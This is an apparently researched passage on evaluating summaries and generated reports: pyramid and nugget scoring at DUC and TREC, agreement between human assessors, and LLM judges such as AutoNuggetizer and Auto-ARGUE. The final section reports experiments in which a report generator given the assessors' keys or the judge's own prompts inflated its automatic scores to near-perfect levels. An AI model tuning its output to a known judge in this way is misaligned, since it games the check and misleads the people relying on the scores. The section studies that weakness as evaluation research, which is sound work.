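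The popular facts also tended to be the vaguer ones. Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues give an example in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*, from a topic on osteoarthritis treatments. All four human summaries said that exercise helps arthritis. Only one said that a type of knee surgery appears to reduce pain, though the reason is unknown. A patient considering surgery would want to know that, but weighting by popularity can push such details, including important caveats, to the bottom of the list.

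The 2006 evaluation separated the systems better, even though it used only four model summaries per topic. Sixteen systems did significantly better than a simple baseline, up from two the year before. The organisers credited both better systems and better training for annotators. But results for individual topics remained erratic. On one of the hardest topics, one of the four best systems came from the lowest-ranked group overall. *Formal and functional assessment of the pyramid method for summary content evaluation* (2009) found that the method's statistical power varied little between 2003, 2005 and 2006.

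### Voting on nuggets

A different problem at TREC was that recall counted only vital nuggets, and many questions had just one or two. For the question about the F-16 fighter, the only vital nugget was that the first F-16s were built in 1974. A system that found plenty of other useful material but missed that date scored zero.

Lin and Demner-Fushman (2006), in *Will Pyramids Built of Nuggets Topple Over?*, found that the median score was zero on 22 of 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. At least half of the runs scored nothing on each of these questions. Scores of zero cannot distinguish a poor response from a slightly better one.

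Their solution was to keep NIST's list of nuggets but have several people label each one as vital or okay. They recruited nine assessors, which made ten sets of labels with NIST's own. The assessors worked quickly and without looking at the documents. If $v_m$ people call nugget $m$ vital, its weight is

$$w_m = \frac{v_m}{\max_k v_k},$$

so the nugget with the most votes always has a weight of 1. Recall becomes

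$$R = \frac{\sum_{m \in A} w_m}{\sum_{n \in V} w_n},$$

where $A$ is the set of nuggets in the response and $V$ is the whole list. The old formula is the special case in which vital nuggets have a weight of 1 and okay nuggets 0. The length allowance stays the same.

For AARP, the American organisation for older people, the votes hardly changed anything. The four nuggets that NIST's assessor had called vital got weights from 0.7 to 1.0, and the five okay nuggets got at most 0.2. After voting, the list still had two almost identically worded nuggets about the millions that AARP receives from product endorsements.

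The new weights reduced the number of questions with a median score of zero to 17 in 2003, 23 in 2004 and 27 in 2005. They also brought the system rankings closer to those that each assessor's labels would have produced alone. The average Kendall's tau was 0.93 to 0.94, up from 0.88 to 0.92 with NIST's labels. Part of this gain is automatic, because each assessor's own votes went into the weights. Adding a second assessor clearly affected the rankings and adding more had little further effect, but the number of questions with a zero median kept falling until there were about five assessors.

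This takes much less work than building a pyramid from summaries, because nobody has to write anything. But the voters can only judge facts already on the list. If the engineer had left the damaged pier out of the Elmford key, ten colleagues voting on the other facts would not have put it back. Lin and Demner-Fushman acknowledge this limitation and consider the trade-off worthwhile.

### The 2006 deployment

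NIST tried the scheme at TREC 2006, alongside the official scores. *Different Structures for Evaluating Answers to Complex Questions* (Dang and Lin, 2007) analyses the results for 75 questions and 59 runs. Eight assessors supplied nine sets of labels, because the person who wrote each list labelled it a second time. The labelling took each assessor a couple of hours.

One question asked for interesting facts about the wedding of Britain's Prince Edward. The table shows how the assessor who wrote the list first labeled each nugget, and in how many of the nine sets that nugget was vital.

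| Nugget | First label | Votes for vital |
|---|---|---|
| They married in St George's Chapel, Windsor | vital | 6 |
| The Queen gave the couple their Wessex titles | okay | 4 |
| They had a long courtship | vital | 3 |
| The Queen was delighted with the match | okay | 3 |
| The marriages of Edward's siblings had all ended in divorce | okay | 2 |
| Edward arranged for William to look more cheerful in a photo | okay | 0 |

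If a response mentions only the titles and the Queen's delight, its recall is zero by the first assessor's labels and (4 + 3)/18, or 0.39, when the facts are weighted by votes. The first assessor also changed their label for the long courtship from "vital" the first time to "okay" the second.

The choice of scoring method made little difference for whole runs, whose average scores under the two methods had a correlation of 0.987. The correlation for individual questions was lower, at 0.870, and in 16.4% of cases the votes turned a zero into a positive score. The votes also made it easier to tell systems apart, with 617 of the 1,711 possible pairs of runs differing significantly, compared with 557 under the official scores.

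Dang and Lin raise the objection that their weights describe a "mythical average user". The first assessor's labels may be idiosyncratic, but they reflect what one real person wanted. As an alternative, they scored each response separately with each set of labels and averaged the results. The two approaches agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.985 for individual questions and 0.996 for runs.

Separate scores do show disagreements between readers that the weights hide. In the wedding example, the recall of the two-fact response also averages 0.39 over the nine sets of labels, but it is zero under three sets and perfect under another, written by someone who considered only the Queen's delight vital. An overseer who saw only the average would not know that the response would satisfy one reader completely and give others nothing they wanted.

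### Weights in recent evaluations

Voting has not become standard. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026), which covers an evaluation of answers generated from retrieved documents, describes the old division of nuggets into vital and okay. Language models assign the labels, human assessors can change them, and the answer score counts only vital nuggets.

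One method in *DoGMaTiQ* ranks nuggets mainly by how often they occur in the source documents, so it doesn't need human summaries. *DoGMaTiQ* acknowledges that the method can miss an essential fact that only a few documents mention. The method may also reward repetition, since a claim from one press release can turn up in dozens of articles.

*MAD-Fact* (2025) applies pyramid weights to the claims in a model's answer, so precision is the total weight of the true claims divided by the total weight of all claims. Suppose the five claims in the original Elmford report had weights of 4 for the corrosion, 4 for the cost, 3 for the length of the repairs, and 1 each for the foot traffic and the opening year. The false traffic figure would then lower precision only to 12/13, or 0.92, instead of 0.8. This weighting is reasonable if the council only wants to know how to repair the bridge, but not if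 it is deciding whether enough people use the bridge to justify the cost.

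## How far human assessors agree

All of these scores depend on human judgements, and two careful people may disagree about which facts belong in the answer key, how important each fact is, or whether a report contains it. Most of the evidence comes from TREC and DUC between 2003 and 2007.

### Which facts belong in the key

The obvious way to measure agreement is to have several people write answer keys for the same question and compare them. Dang and Lin considered this for TREC 2006 but ruled it out as too expensive. Someone would also have had to match the nuggets across answer keys, which is awkward when one person's nugget covers two of another's or implies a different one.

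Pyramid annotators have the narrower task of deciding which passages in a shared set of human summaries express the same fact. Even so, they usually end up with different numbers of SCUs. One annotator might treat "an inspection found corrosion in the cables" as one SCU, while another makes the inspection and the corrosion separate SCUs. Cohen's kappa, a common chance-corrected measure of agreement, therefore can't be used, because it requires both annotators to judge the same list of items. It also gives no credit for partial overlap. Passonneau and colleagues prefer a version of Krippendorff's alpha that does, and two annotators who built pyramids from the same summaries scored 0.81 on it.

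That result comes from earlier work with 100-word summaries. For the 250-word summaries of DUC 2005, building each pyramid twice would have taken too much labour, so a second annotator reviewed each one and the group settled remaining disputes. The 0.81 is also weak evidence of whether two people would choose the same facts, because the writers of the summaries had already chosen them.

The TREC pilot came closer to testing the choice of facts, because the two assessors for each question wrote and applied separate keys, although both worked from the same pool of responses and the same written definition. Voorhees gives the average scores for the eight systems:

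| System | Marked by the question's author | Marked by the other assessor |
|---|---|---|
| F | 0.688 | 0.757 |
| A | 0.606 | 0.687 |
| D | 0.568 | 0.669 |
| G | 0.562 | 0.671 |
| E | 0.555 | 0.657 |
| B | 0.467 | 0.522 |
| C | 0.349 | 0.384 |
| H | 0.330 | 0.365 |

Only D and G changed places, and their scores were almost tied. The two rankings agree on 27 of 28 pairs, so Kendall's tau is 0.93. In the pilot's first round, when the assessors gave each response overall marks for content and organisation, their rankings differed on four pairs, for a tau of 0.71. This is some evidence that people agree more when they judge fact by fact, but the test covered only eight systems. Some of the improvement also probably came from dropping the organisation mark, which the assessors had understood differently.

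The assessors who wrote the questions were also stricter, scoring every system between 0.035 and 0.109 lower than the other assessors did. This did not affect the ranking, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know how good a particular answer was.

### How important each fact is

People agree much less about which nuggets are vital. For the question about Prince Edward's wedding, the nine sets of labels that Dang and Lin print have an alpha of 0.10, barely better than chance. Agreement was higher on the AARP question, where the rounded weights from Lin and Demner-Fushman imply an alpha between 0.4 and 0.6. These are only two questions, and the assessors in both studies were told to label quickly.

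The choice of assessor greatly affected scores on individual questions. The number of 2005 questions with a median score of zero ranged from 35 to 58 out of 75, depending on whose labels Lin and Demner-Fushman used. The system rankings changed much less. Across the three years they studied, the tau between NIST's ranking and the one from another assessor's labels was never below 0.84.

Disagreement about importance isn't necessarily a mistake. Dang and Lin contrast two research traditions. People who label grammar or word senses write elaborate guidelines to make annotators agree, because other programs will use the labels. In search engine evaluation, researchers accept that readers want different things and expect a good system to cope with that. By the search researchers' reasoning, the person who will use a report should decide which facts are vital. The Elmford council may care most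 about cost, while a neighbouring council with the same type of bridge may care most about the corrosion.

Assessors have fewer legitimate reasons to disagree about matching. If one assessor finds the damaged pier mentioned in a report and another does not, either someone has made a mistake or the wording is unclear.

### Whether a text contains a fact

At the 2005 Document Understanding Conference (DUC), 26 untrained people who were short of time matched summaries to pyramids. For each of six of the twenty topics, two people independently marked the same 27 summaries against the same pyramid. These pyramids had between 88 and 171 summary content units (SCUs). Agreement between the two people, measured by kappa, averaged 0.57.

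That figure treats any difference in counts as complete disagreement. Automatic summaries often repeated themselves, so one annotator might find an SCU three times and the other only twice. Passonneau and colleagues therefore calculated a second alpha that gives partial credit, using the Dice coefficient. In this example, the annotators have two occurrences in common and one left over, so the coefficient is (2 × 2)/(2 × 2 + 1), or 0.8, and the pair counts as a fifth of a disagreement. The partial credit is for similar counts, not for facts that a summary only half expresses.

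The table shows this alpha for each topic, along with the correlation between the two annotators' modified pyramid scores.

| DUC topic | Alpha with partial credit | Correlation of modified scores |
|---|---|---|
| 407 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 400 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| 695 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| 426 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| 324 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 633 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.67 as the minimum for reliable work, and only two of the six topics reached it. Those two had the lowest correlations between scores. With so few topics this may be chance, but it shows that higher agreement on facts does not always come with higher agreement on scores.

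One reason is that different facts can add up to the same total. As Nenkova and colleagues point out, two SCUs of weight 2 are worth as much as one of weight 4. In the Elmford pyramid, the damaged pier and the closure of the bridge both have weight 3. Suppose a summary mentions "trouble at the riverbed" that has "affected people crossing". One annotator accepts the first phrase as the pier but finds the second too vague to count as the closure. The other annotator decides the opposite. Their scores are identical, but they disagree about whether the summary warns the council about the pier.

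A constant difference between annotators also doesn't lower the correlation. If one gave every summary 0.1 more than the other did, the correlation would still be perfect. People wrote two of the 27 summaries on each topic, and these scored far higher on average than the systems' summaries. Nenkova and colleagues found that including human summaries inflated the correlations between DUC's various measures, and it probably inflated the correlation here too. Some of the agreement may only reflect how much better people's summaries were than those of 2005 programs.

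Two annotators' modified scores for the same summary differed by 0.056 on average. Nenkova and colleagues consider this acceptable, since they treat scores less than 0.06 apart as equal. But the 25 systems' average scores ranged only from 0.06 to 0.20, and the first-ranked and fourteenth-ranked systems were no more than 0.056 apart.

On topic 324, one annotator was pressed for time and skipped a script for checking consistency. The two annotators' modified scores on that topic differed by about 0.10. A third person marked the same summaries using a smaller pyramid that left out the SCUs of weight 1, and had an alpha of 0.69 with one of the original annotators but 0.56 with the other. With only two sets of marks, nobody could have told from the figures which annotator was the outlier.

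Teufel and van Halteren reported much higher agreement, 0.86 and 0.87, for a similar task with factoids. They counted one decision for each pairing of a sentence with a factoid, so checking a twenty-sentence summary against a list of 153 factoids produces 3,060 decisions. At DUC, the same list would have produced 153 decisions, one per factoid for the whole summary. Most of the extra decisions are easy, because each sentence is unrelated to most of the factoids.

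Counting decisions per sentence rather than per summary changes alpha even if the annotators behave identically. Suppose each annotator finds 30 of the 153 facts, they have 24 in common, and each fact appears in only one sentence. Alpha is then 0.75 when counted per summary and 0.80 when counted per sentence. Nenkova and colleagues attribute only part of the reported gap to the method of counting, because their annotators also had longer summaries to mark.

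### Content outside the key

DUC's annotators disagreed most about how to divide up material that matched nothing in the pyramid. Many reported being unsure what to do with it. They had no fixed list to work through, as they did when matching, so they had to decide for themselves where one fact ended and the next began.

The original pyramid score depends on this count. The Elmford summary in the previous section scored 0.71, with three facts from the pyramid and one from outside it, the year the bridge opened. If the summary had given the year by saying "it opened in 1968 as a crossing for mill workers", one annotator might still count that as one unit and score the summary 0.71, while another might count three units and score it 0.5.

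The modified score avoids this count, but someone who checks a report's own claims can't, because they have to split up the whole text. In the original Elmford report, four of five claims had support, for a precision of 0.8. If another checker split the sentence about the inspection into three claims (its date, the corrosion and the corrosion's location), six of seven would have support and precision would rise to 0.86, even though both checkers would have found the same error.

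### Judging the same answers twice

Two assessors may disagree because they apply different standards or because one makes a careless mistake. TREC has some evidence on such mistakes, because research groups occasionally submitted the same answers twice and NIST's assessors marked both copies without knowing they were duplicates.

In 2004, 13 pairs of runs gave identical responses to the open-ended questions, which were scored using nuggets. The same assessor marked every response to a question, and Voorhees reports that the average scores of identical runs never differed by more than 0.012. Scores for individual questions were less consistent. In one pair, 12 of the 64 questions received different scores. In another pair 10 did, but the differences cancelled out and the averages matched to three decimal places. NIST left the discrepancies in the results because correcting them would have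 hidden the assessors' natural error rate.

Ruthven, Azzopardi and colleagues (2007), in *Intra-assessor consistency in question answering*, examined a similar case from TREC 2006, where they had submitted two identical sets of 137 answers to 30 complex questions. The assessors found 86 nuggets in the first set and 89 in the second. Although the totals were close, the same assessor, reading the same sentences, marked about 13% of the nuggets as present in one set and absent from the other.

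Consistency here is the number of nuggets that an assessor found both times divided by the number found at least once. The average was 0.85, but individual assessors ranged from 0.61 to 0.95. Assessors were no more consistent on vital nuggets than on okay ones. The type of question made the most difference. Consistency was 0.97 for questions about evidence that goods had moved from one place to another, but only 0.54 for questions about someone's position on an issue. The nuggets that assessors missed tended to be more abstract. There were only six questions of each type, so the figures by type are rough. If the pattern holds, people will check a report's dates and shipments more reliably than its account of what a government or company believes.

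Lin and Zhang (2007), in *Deconstructing nuggets*, also used identical answers that assessors had judged twice at TREC 2006. They simulated inconsistent assessors to estimate how much the scores would vary, so that researchers could tell which differences between systems to trust.

People outside NIST have sometimes repeated its work. In *Nuggeteer*, Marton and Radul (2006) spent about six hours correcting their program's guesses by hand for the best run on the 75 open-ended questions of 2005. They found 90% of the matches that NIST's assessors had recorded, and 78% of the matches they marked were also in NIST's records. The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side, because Marton and Radul started from a program's suggestions and NIST credited only the best passage when several contained the same nugget. Marton and Radul were also often tempted to add nuggets to the key, so they disagreed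 with NIST about what belonged in it as well as about matching.

Most of these figures are almost twenty years old, and the newer TREC evaluations are so large that repeating the human work would be very expensive. Lawrie and colleagues report that assessors at RAGTIME in 2025 found at least one nugget in 9,485 of the 24,399 report sentences. A nugget counted only if the sentence's citations supported it, so a full repeat would have to judge both the nuggets and the citations. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) cites the cost of repeating human work as the reason so few studies examine whether people agree about which documents are relevant to a search. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) compares human assessors with an automatic method on the TREC 2024 RAG track and also finds strong agreement on the scores of whole runs.

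### From fifty topics to one report

Averaging explains why rankings are so much more reliable than individual verdicts. Suppose an assessor's slips typically shift the score of one report by $\sigma$, and that the slips on different topics are independent. Some scores will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. The variance of an average over $n$ topics is $\sigma^2/n$, which makes the typical error

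$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

If the error in one report's score is 0.15, the error in the average over 50 topics is 0.15/√50, or about 0.02. An error of 0.15 is plausible when the answer key is short, since one doubtful match changes recall by 0.25 if the key has four vital nuggets.

If two systems deserve average scores of 0.65 and 0.60, and an assessor marks one report from each, the worse system will score higher about 41% of the time, assuming the errors follow a normal distribution. With 50 reports from each, that falls to about 5%. An overseer with only one report can't average out the errors this way, so a report that deserves 0.70 will fall below a pass mark of 0.60 about a quarter of the time.

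Even in a large evaluation, adding questions improves precision slowly. NIST estimated that in the 2003 definitions task, which had 50 questions, two systems' scores had to differ by 0.1 for 95% confidence that one system was better. This margin is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it would take 200 questions. Part of the margin comes from the choice of questions, because some suit one system better than another. Someone approving a single report can ignore that part, but not the assessor's errors.

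Averaging over topics does not reduce a bias that affects every topic. If an assessor's scores are always too high or too low by $b$, the typical error becomes

$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}.$$

In the TREC pilot, the two groups of assessors differed by about 0.07 on average. With a bias of that size and a $\sigma$ of 0.15, the error is about 0.17 for one report and still about 0.07 for 50. More topics would hardly reduce it further. If the bias affects all systems equally, it doesn't change their ranking, because it cancels out when their scores are compared. A bias that favours particular systems makes the ranking unreliable. For example, assessors might habitually give vague but fluent sentences the benefit of the doubt.

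An overseer who has only one report can reduce scoring error by using more assessors, though not by adding topics. If the assessors' errors are independent, averaging the scores of four people cuts an error of 0.15 to 0.075. Averaging doesn't reduce errors they share, such as those caused by a gap in the answer key. The assessors' individual verdicts are more useful than the average. If three assessors find the warning about the pier and the fourth does not, the council should read that passage itself.

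## Letting a model write the key and match it

RAGTIME's assessors had to compare more than 24,000 sentences with their answer keys, and few organisations could afford that. Researchers have tried to automate the matching since 2005. POURPRE, a program by Lin and Demner-Fushman, scored each nugget by the share of its words that appeared in the response. Marton and Radul's Nuggeteer also counted shared words, but it gave a separate verdict on each nugget and could reuse assessors' earlier verdicts. Shared words are a poor guide to meaning, though. The nugget "The river has undermined one of the piers" has no words in common with "Erosion weakened a bridge support", which means roughly the same thing, but shares almost all its words with "The river has not undermined any of the piers", which contradicts it. Programs that automate the pyramid method are designed to compare meanings instead.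 Mayfield and colleagues describe one from 2019 that splits human summaries into clauses and turns each clause into a list of numbers, so that clauses with similar meanings get similar numbers.

People still had to write the keys or summaries for these programs, but a language model can both write the key and match it.

### AutoNuggetizer

*The Great Nugget Recall* describes AutoNuggetizer, a tool built for the TREC 2024 RAG track. Systems in that track searched a collection of web pages and wrote answers of up to 400 words. AutoNuggetizer marks the answers in six steps, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the text in steps 2, 3 and 5.

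1. A program called UMBRELA grades passages from the collection and selects those that are at least related to the question.
2. GPT-4o goes through the passages in several turns, revising a list of up to 30 nuggets as it goes. Each nugget has at most twelve words, and the most important come first.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget vital or okay, up to ten at a time.
4. The program sorts the nuggets by importance and keeps the first 20. This usually removes a few okay nuggets and occasionally a vital one.
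5. GPT-4o compares the answer with up to ten nuggets at a time and decides whether each is a full match, a partial match or no match.
6. The program calculates the scores.

The "strict" scores give no credit for partial matches. Let $p_i$ be 1 if nugget $i$ is a full match and 0 otherwise, $N$ the number of nuggets in the key and $N_v$ the number of vital ones. Then

$$A_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\sum_{i} p_i}{N}, \qquad V_{\text{strict}} = \frac{\sum_{i \text{ vital}} p_i}{N_v}.$$

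The vital score is the main one. Both scores measure recall, and neither has the length penalty that TREC used in 2003. Instead, a 400-word limit keeps systems from padding their answers.

None of the six steps checks whether a statement is true. UMBRELA grades passages for relevance, so a false statement in a relevant passage can become a nugget. If a local news article wrongly reported that 900 people a day use the Elmford footbridge, the key might require that figure, and a report with the correct figure of 90 would lose marks.

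### One answer and two keys

The developers illustrate the method with a question from Bing's search logs, "how did african rulers contribute to the triangle trade", which is about the Atlantic slave trade. GPT-4o wrote an answer, and the developers print the verdicts on it for five nuggets from each of two keys. GPT-4o also wrote the first key and matched the answer against it. For the second key, a NIST assessor edited a model's draft and did the matching by hand.

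| Key | What African rulers did | Grade | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | full |
| Automatic | Waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | none |
| Automatic | Exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partial |
| Automatic | Played a crucial part in the trade's scale | vital | full |
| Automatic | Increased internal slavery through the trade | okay | partial |
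| Edited | Sold slaves to European traders | vital | full |
| Edited | Sold war captives | okay | none |
| Edited | Sold criminals | okay | none |
| Edited | Sold debtors | okay | none |
| Edited | Had a lasting negative impact on Africa | okay | none |

On the automatic nuggets, the answer scores 2/4 for vital nuggets and 2/5 for all nuggets. On the edited ones it scores 1/1 and 1/5. These are not its official scores, because both keys have more nuggets than the five shown. The edited key has at least three other vital nuggets, including one about alliances with European traders.

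The model did not count the nugget about firearms as a full match, which looks wrong. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) print the whole answer in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*. It says that the rulers received guns from Europe and exchanged captives for goods that were often luxuries or weapons. That seems to cover the whole nugget. A full match would raise the vital score from 2/4 to 3/4.

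Both keys also have the faults that Hildebrandt and colleagues found in TREC's early keys. The full automatic key has fifteen nuggets, nine of them vital. One vital nugget is that the rulers waged wars to capture slaves, and another is that they captured slaves in raids and wars, so an answer that leaves out the wars can lose marks twice. The assessor's key has separate nuggets for the sale of war captives, criminals and debtors, so an answer that mentions only "slaves" misses all three.

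### The TREC 2024 comparison

NIST's assessors marked 45 runs on 56 topics. For 36 topics they edited a model's draft of the key, which took about an hour per topic. For the other 20 they wrote the key from scratch, which took about two and a half hours per topic. At those rates, writing keys for all 301 of the track's topics would take about 750 hours, and editing a model's drafts would take about 300 hours. The assessors did all the matching by hand without seeing the model's verdicts.

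The fully automatic process ranked the runs much as the assessors did. Kendall's tau between the two rankings on the vital score was 0.887 for topics with edited keys and 0.727 for topics with manual keys. If there were no ties, the two methods ordered about 6% of the pairs of runs differently with edited keys and 14% with manual keys.

Some of the gap between these figures comes from the smaller number of topics with manual keys. When the developers used only 20 of the topics with edited keys, tau fell to 0.826. They suggest the rest of the gap may come from anchoring, since assessors who start with a model's draft may end up with a list that resembles it. If so, the 0.887 partly measures how much of the draft the assessors kept.

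Agreement was much lower when the developers ranked the answers to each question separately. Average tau was 0.36 to 0.54, depending on the type of key and the score. With edited keys and the vital score it was 0.490, so the two methods ordered about a quarter of the answer pairs differently. The developers consider the automatic process inadequate for diagnosing faults in individual answers.

The study also tested a compromise in which the model matched answers against the human-edited keys. This raised the within-topic tau from 0.490 to 0.662 and cut the share of reversed pairs to about 17%. Tau also rose with manual keys. But some improvement was inevitable, because the assessors and the model were now using the same key. Two assessors who wrote separate keys for a question would also rank the answers somewhat differently. The study did not measure by how much, so the 0.490 may be no worse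 than the agreement between two people.

With the edited keys, the model labeled 27.2% of nugget-answer pairs as full matches, compared with 35.6% for the assessors. They agreed on a full match for 23.8% of pairs, so the assessors agreed with seven out of eight of the model's full matches, but the model missed a third of theirs. The model also used the partial label almost three times as often, for 18.7% of pairs against 6.6%, and the strict scores count a partial match as a miss.

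A test at TREC 2006 provides a rough comparison. Assessors unknowingly marked the same answers twice, and of the nuggets they found at least once, they found 85% both times. The same calculation for the model and the assessors in 2024 gives 61%, with either type of key. The tasks were different, and a second assessor would be a fairer comparison than the same person marking twice. Still, a model's verdict on a single nugget is clearly not yet interchangeable with a NIST assessor's.

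### Marking reports with citations

AutoNuggetizer ignores citations. ARGUE, a framework proposed by Mayfield and colleagues, counts a nugget only if the sentence containing it cites a document that supports it. The framework uses up to eight yes-or-no questions to decide whether each sentence of a report earns credit, loses credit or has no effect on the score. The questions include whether the sentence has a citation, whether the cited document supports the sentence and whether the sentence answers a nugget question.

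In the example about *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame*, the report has 16 sentences. Five earn credit, five need no citation (such as an introductory sentence), two accurately cite facts outside the key, and four lack a citation but aren't penalized. Precision is therefore 5/5, or 1, although it is based on fewer than a third of the sentences. The five credited sentences answer three of the five nugget questions, so recall is 0.6.

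Auto-ARGUE is a version in which a language model answers the questions, normally using a key written by people. RAGTIME tested it in 2025 on reports of up to 2,000 characters, which assessors also marked. Lawrie and colleagues report how closely the two rankings of the runs agreed:

| Measure | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Nuggets covered, with supporting citations | 0.549 |
| Sentences that their citations support | 0.663 |
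| The two combined (F1) | 0.622 |

The scores were further apart. The assessors gave their highest coverage score, 0.232, to a run that Auto-ARGUE scored at 0.426. Another run ranked fourth on Auto-ARGUE's coverage score but 37th on the assessors'.

At RAGTIME the model was more lenient than the assessors, whereas at TREC 2024 it was stricter. Citations probably explain much of the difference. A nugget counted at RAGTIME only if every citation on its sentence fully supported the sentence, and the assessors rejected far more citations than Auto-ARGUE did. The run that the assessors scored highest for citation support got 0.643 from them and 0.934 from Auto-ARGUE.

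The assessors' scores may also be too low. A mistake in distributing the work left almost a third of the citation checks undone, so the organisers had GPT-5 Mini, an OpenAI model, do them. It was so strict that counting every missing check as a failure would have produced almost the same coverage rankings.

RAGTIME also asked for reports of up to 10,000 characters, roughly 1,600 words. The organisers considered human marking too expensive for these, so they used only Auto-ARGUE. Its rankings of the runs on long reports agreed only moderately with its rankings on short ones, with a tau of 0.583 for coverage. The disagreement may reflect real differences between the systems or noise in the marking, and there is no way to tell which without human marks. The evidence that Auto-ARGUE works therefore comes from short reports, even though the main reason to use it is to mark long ones.

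### Generating the questions and answers

*DoGMaTiQ* (2026) automates the writing of ARGUE's keys. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet summarises each document retrieved by a search engine, then writes one to six question-and-answer pairs from the summary. The program merges questions that mean the same thing. If one document gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 metres, either answer counts as correct in the merged nugget. A second model removes answers that look implausible or contradict the others. The program then rates each question on 19 criteria, such as clarity and fit with the reader's goal, and a language model judges all but two of them. A small statistical model, trained to tell nuggets written by people from the program's own, weighs the ratings to select the best 20 questions.

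When Auto-ARGUE marked the RAGTIME runs with these keys and then with the human-written ones, the two rankings had a tau of 0.734. Choosing 20 questions at random from the same candidates lowered the tau to 0.591, and choosing the ones that came up most often lowered it to 0.541. This suggests that how often documents mention a fact is a poor substitute for the judgement of the human writers whose choices make up a pyramid.

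A harder test is to compare the automatic scores with those from assessors who did both jobs, writing the key and matching it:

| Key | Matching | Tau on NeuCLIR 2024 | Tau on RAGTIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by assessors | Auto-ARGUE | 0.630 | 0.578 |
| Written by DoGMaTiQ | Auto-ARGUE | 0.586 | 0.505 |
| Random choice of DoGMaTiQ's questions | Auto-ARGUE | 0.552 | 0.372 |

Most of the disagreement with the assessors was present even when the model used the assessors' own keys. Replacing those with model-written keys made the rankings only a little worse. Auto-ARGUE's verdicts are also not entirely stable. Its developers had reported a tau of 0.73 for the NeuCLIR comparison in the first row, but a repeat gave 0.63. The DoGMaTiQ team attributes the drop to randomness in the model and to later, stricter versions of Auto-ARGUE.

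*Too Many Questions* (Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler way to make a key, in which a model wrote up to 20 questions for each topic in three TREC 2025 tracks. In one version the model saw only the request. In another it compared pairs of reports, picked the better one and wrote questions that the winner answered much better than the loser. Across the methods, tau with the official rankings ranged from roughly 0.6 to 0.8. Keys written from the request alone were competitive on two of the three tracks, often with as few as five questions. The researchers suggest this may be because the topics are too easy for current models, or because the organisers used models to develop them.

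Their scoring rule also shows that a method with a high tau can still misjudge a single report. A model graded each report from 0 to 5 on every question, and the rankings often matched the official ones best when a report's score was its highest grade on any question. Under that rule, a report that explained the corrosion in the Elmford footbridge perfectly would get full marks even if it never mentioned the pier. The rule can help rank systems, because better systems tend to give better answers in general, but the council couldn't use it to find out what a report has left out.

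### The RAG track in 2025 and 2026

Models also had a larger part in writing the requests for the 2025 RAG track. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, suitable long requests were hard to find and laborious to write, so the organisers generated them automatically from groups of related search queries. One OpenAI model then split each request into subtopics and labelled them vital or okay, a second refined the list, and people reviewed and edited the result. One request, about the impact of sport on society, has nine subtopics, including athletes' pay and the business of sport. NIST's assessors graded documents by how many subtopics they covered, and the organisers then linked nuggets to the same subtopics.

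In 2026 the track moved to reports of up to 1,024 words on 119 requests. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (Zendel, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports on the team's seven runs, which NIST evaluated on 17 requests in one batch and 25 in another. Six of the seven beat the track's median for coverage on all three sets of criteria. The best run covered 89.2% of the vital items in the first batch, tying the track's highest score.

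NIST's assessors also compared reports side by side, including those from two of the team's runs, and did not always prefer the reports with the best coverage. In the first batch, they judged each report as a whole and favoured the run that used GLM-5, an open-weight model, despite its lower coverage. In the second batch, they had nuggets to guide them and favoured a run that used one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. The requests also changed between batches, so the nuggets may not explain the reversal. But coverage and overall preference are evidently different things, and a reader may like a report that omits facts on the key.

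In the team's own tests, the results varied widely with the choice of judge. Three versions of GPT-5.6 compared the team's reports with those from the organisers' baseline on the same 20 topics. One version picked the team's report 17.5% of the time, another 25% and the third 45%. These judges were choosing between whole reports, which is a cruder task than matching nuggets.

### Circularity

One objection to using one model to judge another is that both may notice and overlook the same facts. Suppose an agent and a model that writes answer keys read the same ten articles about the Elmford footbridge. If both focus on the corrosion in the headlines and overlook a sentence about the pier near the end of one article, the report can get perfect recall. That score would reflect the models' agreement about what matters, even though the report left out the fact the council most needed.

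Some systems now also build their own answer keys to guide their writing. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CRUCIBLE, which writes 20 question-and-answer nuggets for each request, using a process much like DoGMaTiQ's. CRUCIBLE then searches the documents for passages that answer each question, condenses the best passage for each into one sentence with one citation, and combines the sentences into a report. Before it chooses the sentences, it can also discard candidates that fail the tests in Auto-ARGUE's prompts. Similarly, several of the RMIT team's systems begin by listing up to eight things the report must include.

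Working out what a reader needs and then looking for it can make an agent's reports better. CRUCIBLE's basic version had a recall of 0.584 on NeuCLIR's topics, as measured by Auto-ARGUE with keys that assessors had written without help from a model. The best system from the original evaluation had 0.508, and an ordinary research agent had 0.177.

To see how far such methods could inflate a score, CRUCIBLE's developers gave it information it should not have had. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing CRUCIBLE's nuggets with the assessors' own raised recall by 44% to 59%. When the developers also let it filter its sentences with Auto-ARGUE's prompts, it scored between 0.97 and 0.99 on every measure. They then compared two of its reports on one topic, one written with this information and one without, and could not agree which had more relevant facts.

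That experiment simulated a complete leak, but CRUCIBLE's entries at TREC 2025 show a milder version of the problem. When the system filtered its sentences, Auto-ARGUE's score for citation support rose from 0.83 to 0.99 and hardly differed between the filtered versions. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, the scores for CRUCIBLE's different versions ranged from 0.59 to 0.80. Auto-ARGUE's scores were therefore much too high and no longer distinguished the versions. Some of the improvement was real, because a CRUCIBLE run also received the assessors' highest score for citation support among RAGTIME's multilingual runs.

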